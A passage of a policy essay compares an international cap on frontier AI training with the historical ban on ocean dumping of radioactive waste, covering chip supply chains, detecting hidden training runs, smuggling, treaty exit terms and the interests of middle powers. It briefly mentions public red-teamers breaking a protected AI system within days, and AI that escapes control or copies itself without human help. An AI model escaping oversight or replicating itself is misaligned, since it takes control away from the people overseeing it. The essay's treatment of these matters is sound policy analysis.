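Some progress would continue even under a cap on computing power, because developers would still find better data and methods. Finke (2026) makes this point about caps in general in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. That progress would make a cap easier for developers to accept. It would also make the cap less effective, which is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well.

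### Who could refuse, as the seamen did?

In theory, the companies that make chips and chip-making equipment have more control over AI than the seamen's union had over dumping. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Scher estimates that about three factories make the most important component. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, found that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each civilian good that governments control because it could help make nuclear weapons.

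There is already evidence that cutting off supplies works. American export controls restrict what China can buy, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028. But the United States organised those controls against its rival, and nobody has tried to use the supply chain to restrain the United States.

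Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would find that much harder. They depend on the United States for security or trade, and their companies earn a great deal from the boom, whereas the seamen gave up one voyage. A boycott would also leave American companies with the chips they already have, so it would slow growth without stopping current training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s.

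Forethought proposes that middle powers prepare to sell chips and equipment to China instead of the United States if the United States denies them access to its models. It admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider. Carrying out the threat would also speed up one side of the race. A boycott like the seamen's would have to cut off both countries at once.

AI company staff are closer to the seamen in one respect, since nobody can train a frontier model without them. Leading researchers are scarce, and Abecassis and colleagues think a shortage of them helps explain why Meta struggled to reach the frontier. If enough researchers at one company refused to work on a model, they could probably delay it. But the seamen's union covered crews at many employers, and foreign unions joined in. Researchers would have to organise across rival companies and in China, or their refusal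 would mainly help a competitor. They would also be refusing their main work, whereas dumping was a tiny part of what seamen did. No such refusal appears to have stopped a frontier training run.

The people who build data centres and supply them with electricity may be a better match for the seamen. Like the drums of waste, a data centre is a physical object that needs workers, and its neighbours may object to it. This is only an inference from the dumping case, however, and a company that meets resistance in one place can often build in another.

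### Finding a hidden training run

Large data centres are easier to find than a ship dropping drums in mid-ocean. Companies advertise them, and Scher notes that one H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so 50,000 of them use as much as a town. Small sites are harder to find.

How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Suppose that an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. A thousand of them would reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in

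10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days, while using as much power as a large village. Epoch AI's rough estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, is 500 times that limit. A run of that size would take 100,000 H100s nearly five months. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding the larger site, so a high limit is easier to enforce than a low one. But a high limit also permits more dangerous models, if computing power is a good guide to danger.

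Smuggling shows how far detection falls short today. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's total. The thousand chips in the example would be one in 660 of the middle estimate. Some of the traffic leaves traces in public records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the matching exports. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, found diverted chips in public records and thought its findings "almost certainly understate" the amount.

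Outsiders could learn this much without inspections, which is more than the other parties to the London Convention learned about Soviet dumping. But the estimate's upper end is more than five times its lower end, and the United States was trying hard to stop the trade.

A treaty could add checks on what declared chips are doing. In one check that Scher describes, the owner records the chips' calculations and inspectors repeat a small sample elsewhere to see whether the results match. Another check would limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. This would hamper large training runs, which require chips to exchange results constantly, but it wouldn't stop ordinary use, because answering users' questions requires much less traffic. Both methods are at an early stage, and better ways to train across distant sites could make the speed limit ineffective. Neither method would detect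 forbidden research, so whistleblowers would matter, as they did in Russia.

### How a pause would end

Opponents of dumping won a temporary pause, then one with no expiry date, and finally a binding ban. The technology of dumping changed little during that time. During an AI pause, chips would keep accumulating and methods would keep improving unless the agreement covered them too, so developers could advance very quickly once the pause ended. The terms for ending a pause therefore matter more for AI than they did for dumping.

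Finke examines these terms for an agreement in which NATO members and China cap the computing power used to train a model. Finke also reviews eight earlier agreements or groups of agreements on weapons and the environment. None has criteria for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Their provisions on ending mostly cover what happens when one state wants to leave.

Finke grades possible conditions for raising the cap by four tests: whether the condition tracks the real risk (accuracy), whether everyone can tell when developers have met it (verifiability), how much freedom it leaves governments, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent. The table sets some of these grades beside the nearest parallels in the dumping case. The parallels are inferences and do not come from Finke's paper.

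| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for governments | Precedent | Nearest parallel in the dumping case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High | The expiry dates rejected in 1985 |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | The studies required in 1985 |
| No condition for ending | Medium | High | Low | Medium | The 1993 ban, apart from its periodic reviews |
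| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | Leaving the Convention on six months' notice |

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for safely raising the cap. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

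Under this design the cap lapses unless the parties agree to keep it. Opponents of dumping won the reverse in 1985, an open-ended pause. They could insist on that because their resolution was not binding and did not need Britain's signature. An AI treaty would need American and Chinese signatures, and the two governments might sign only if it had an expiry date. An expiry date could seriously weaken the agreement, since Finke warns that developers who expected it to lapse would use the remaining time to prepare for larger runs.

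A party could also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke has in mind an outsider that suddenly obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit. The fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far is around four months, so the notice period should let the parties respond before the outsider pulls ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out. Such a clause carries the risk that a party will use it, as the United States did when it left the treaty on missile defences in 2002.

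Nobody could meet the 1985 requirement to prove dumping harmless, and a treaty that banned larger AI models until someone proved them harmless would probably be just as hard to satisfy. Researchers have proposed AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, but Finke notes that many developers treat such guarantees as unachievable. The United States and China would recognise the treaty as a permanent ban and would be unlikely to sign it.

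Passing an easier test may not show much about a model's safety. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Companies would also spend a lot of money on passing whatever test the treaty set, whether or not their models became safer.

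A workable clause would probably have to specify the test, who judges it and what happens if the judges disagree. The 1985 resolution specified none of these, and its vagueness helped the majority. Non-practising states could instead ask for a narrower duty on developers to give independent testers the evidence and access they need. That would address Nauru's problem, that its opponents had most of the data, without requiring anyone to prove something that can't be proved.

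### Governments that want AI too

People in Kiribati didn't want a share of Japan's dumping, but most governments without frontier AI do want the technology. Abecassis and colleagues say these governments must choose between "dependency" and "weakness". If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can raise the price, copy their data or cut them off. If they avoid those models, their economies and armed forces may fall behind.

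Under the proposal, written by 29 researchers and policy specialists, these countries would build frontier models together. It notes that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The EU plans five large computing centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip equals one H100, the centres would have the equivalent of at least 500,000 H100s, or 2.5% of the world total in May 2026. The partnership would start far behind, but its members would have a reason to keep frontier training legal. Similarly, France and West Germany abstained in 1983 because they hoped to dump again.

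A government can acquire a stake in the AI industry without building a model. Forethought suggests that middle powers host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to their models, and buy shares in those companies. It also thinks these countries could press for a slowdown, but each data centre they host would make a slowdown more expensive for them.

The same wish for benefits could help hold a treaty together. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and kept access to nuclear power. Belfield proposes a version for AI in which only countries with approved safety rules and inspections could import advanced chips. But it has to start with the countries that control the chips, above all the United States, so practising states could use it to bring in the others, not the other way round.

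### When the experts disagree

Every review of dumping found a very small risk to individuals, and the parties banned it anyway. Experts on AI have no similar agreement about its risks. Finke writes that leading figures in both the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the danger of AI with that of nuclear war, but expects that a survey of experts in the two countries would produce "many contradictory responses and no clear majority". Scher counts this disagreement as a difference between AI and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which almost everyone regards as dangerous.

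If the pessimists are right, the case for limiting AI is far stronger than the case against dumping ever was. Almost all the expected harm from dumping would fall on other countries, whereas an AI that escaped human control would threaten the country that built it along with everyone else. An American or Chinese leader who believed this would have a self-interested reason to stop, which Britain never had.

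But a leader who doubts it can find respected experts who agree, much as delegations in 1985 found support for opposite policies in the same report. Being too cautious would also do more harm with AI than with dumping. If dumping was safe, the ban made some countries spend more on storing waste, whereas a ban on safe frontier AI would delay medical and economic gains for people everywhere, including in the countries that voted for it. A majority could therefore override the experts on dumping while losing little itself, but it could not do so on AI.

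### The treaty no nuclear-armed state joined

In 2017, states without nuclear weapons adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Finke reports that it has 95 signatories, more than twice the number of states that voted for the dumping ban, but no nuclear-armed state has signed. The treaty has no end date. A party must give 12 months' notice to leave, and remains bound if it is at war when the notice runs out, but these rules don't apply to states that never joined.

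This is the kind of treaty that states without frontier AI could most easily produce. The nuclear-armed states are few and powerful, as the states with frontier AI are, and they value the weapons the treaty prohibits. They also stayed outside the treaty, so its members could not outvote them. It is hard to tell which of these differences from dumping mattered most, but the value of the weapons was probably more important than the voting rules. Nuclear-armed states could have opted out of a ban even if they had belonged to a treaty like the London Convention, and Japan gave up its plan without ever joining the South Pacific's regional treaties against dumping.

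On the sceptical reading, if limits on frontier AI come at all, they will come from Washington and Beijing. Nuclear history supports this, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections and limits on their missiles when each wanted to restrain the other. Other governments could offer technical help or press both sides to talk, but a majority vote would add little. Timing also supports this reading, because the dumping ban came ten years after the islands proposed it, while AI companies now release better models every few months.

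Between 1983 and 1993, the states that dumped waste gave up the practice after protests, boycotts and alternatives on land had made it less useful to them. On a hopeful reading, campaigners and middle powers might do the same to frontier AI by making data centres harder to build, denying markets to untested models, or convincing leaders that the danger is real. They could also draft a treaty in advance in case an accident changed minds. All of this is inference, and the amount of money involved in AI makes this much harder than stopping a ship.

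The sceptical reading fits the evidence better for a general cap on frontier training. The hopeful one is more plausible for narrower rules, because the dumping ban was also narrow, covering the drums but not the far more valuable pipelines. Finke mentions possible limits on specific abilities, including AI that can copy itself without human help and AI that can do a large share of today's mental work. Companies hope to make a fortune from AI that does mental work and probably have much less to gain from AI that copies itself, so a rule against self-copying AI would be a more realistic goal for states that don't build frontier models.
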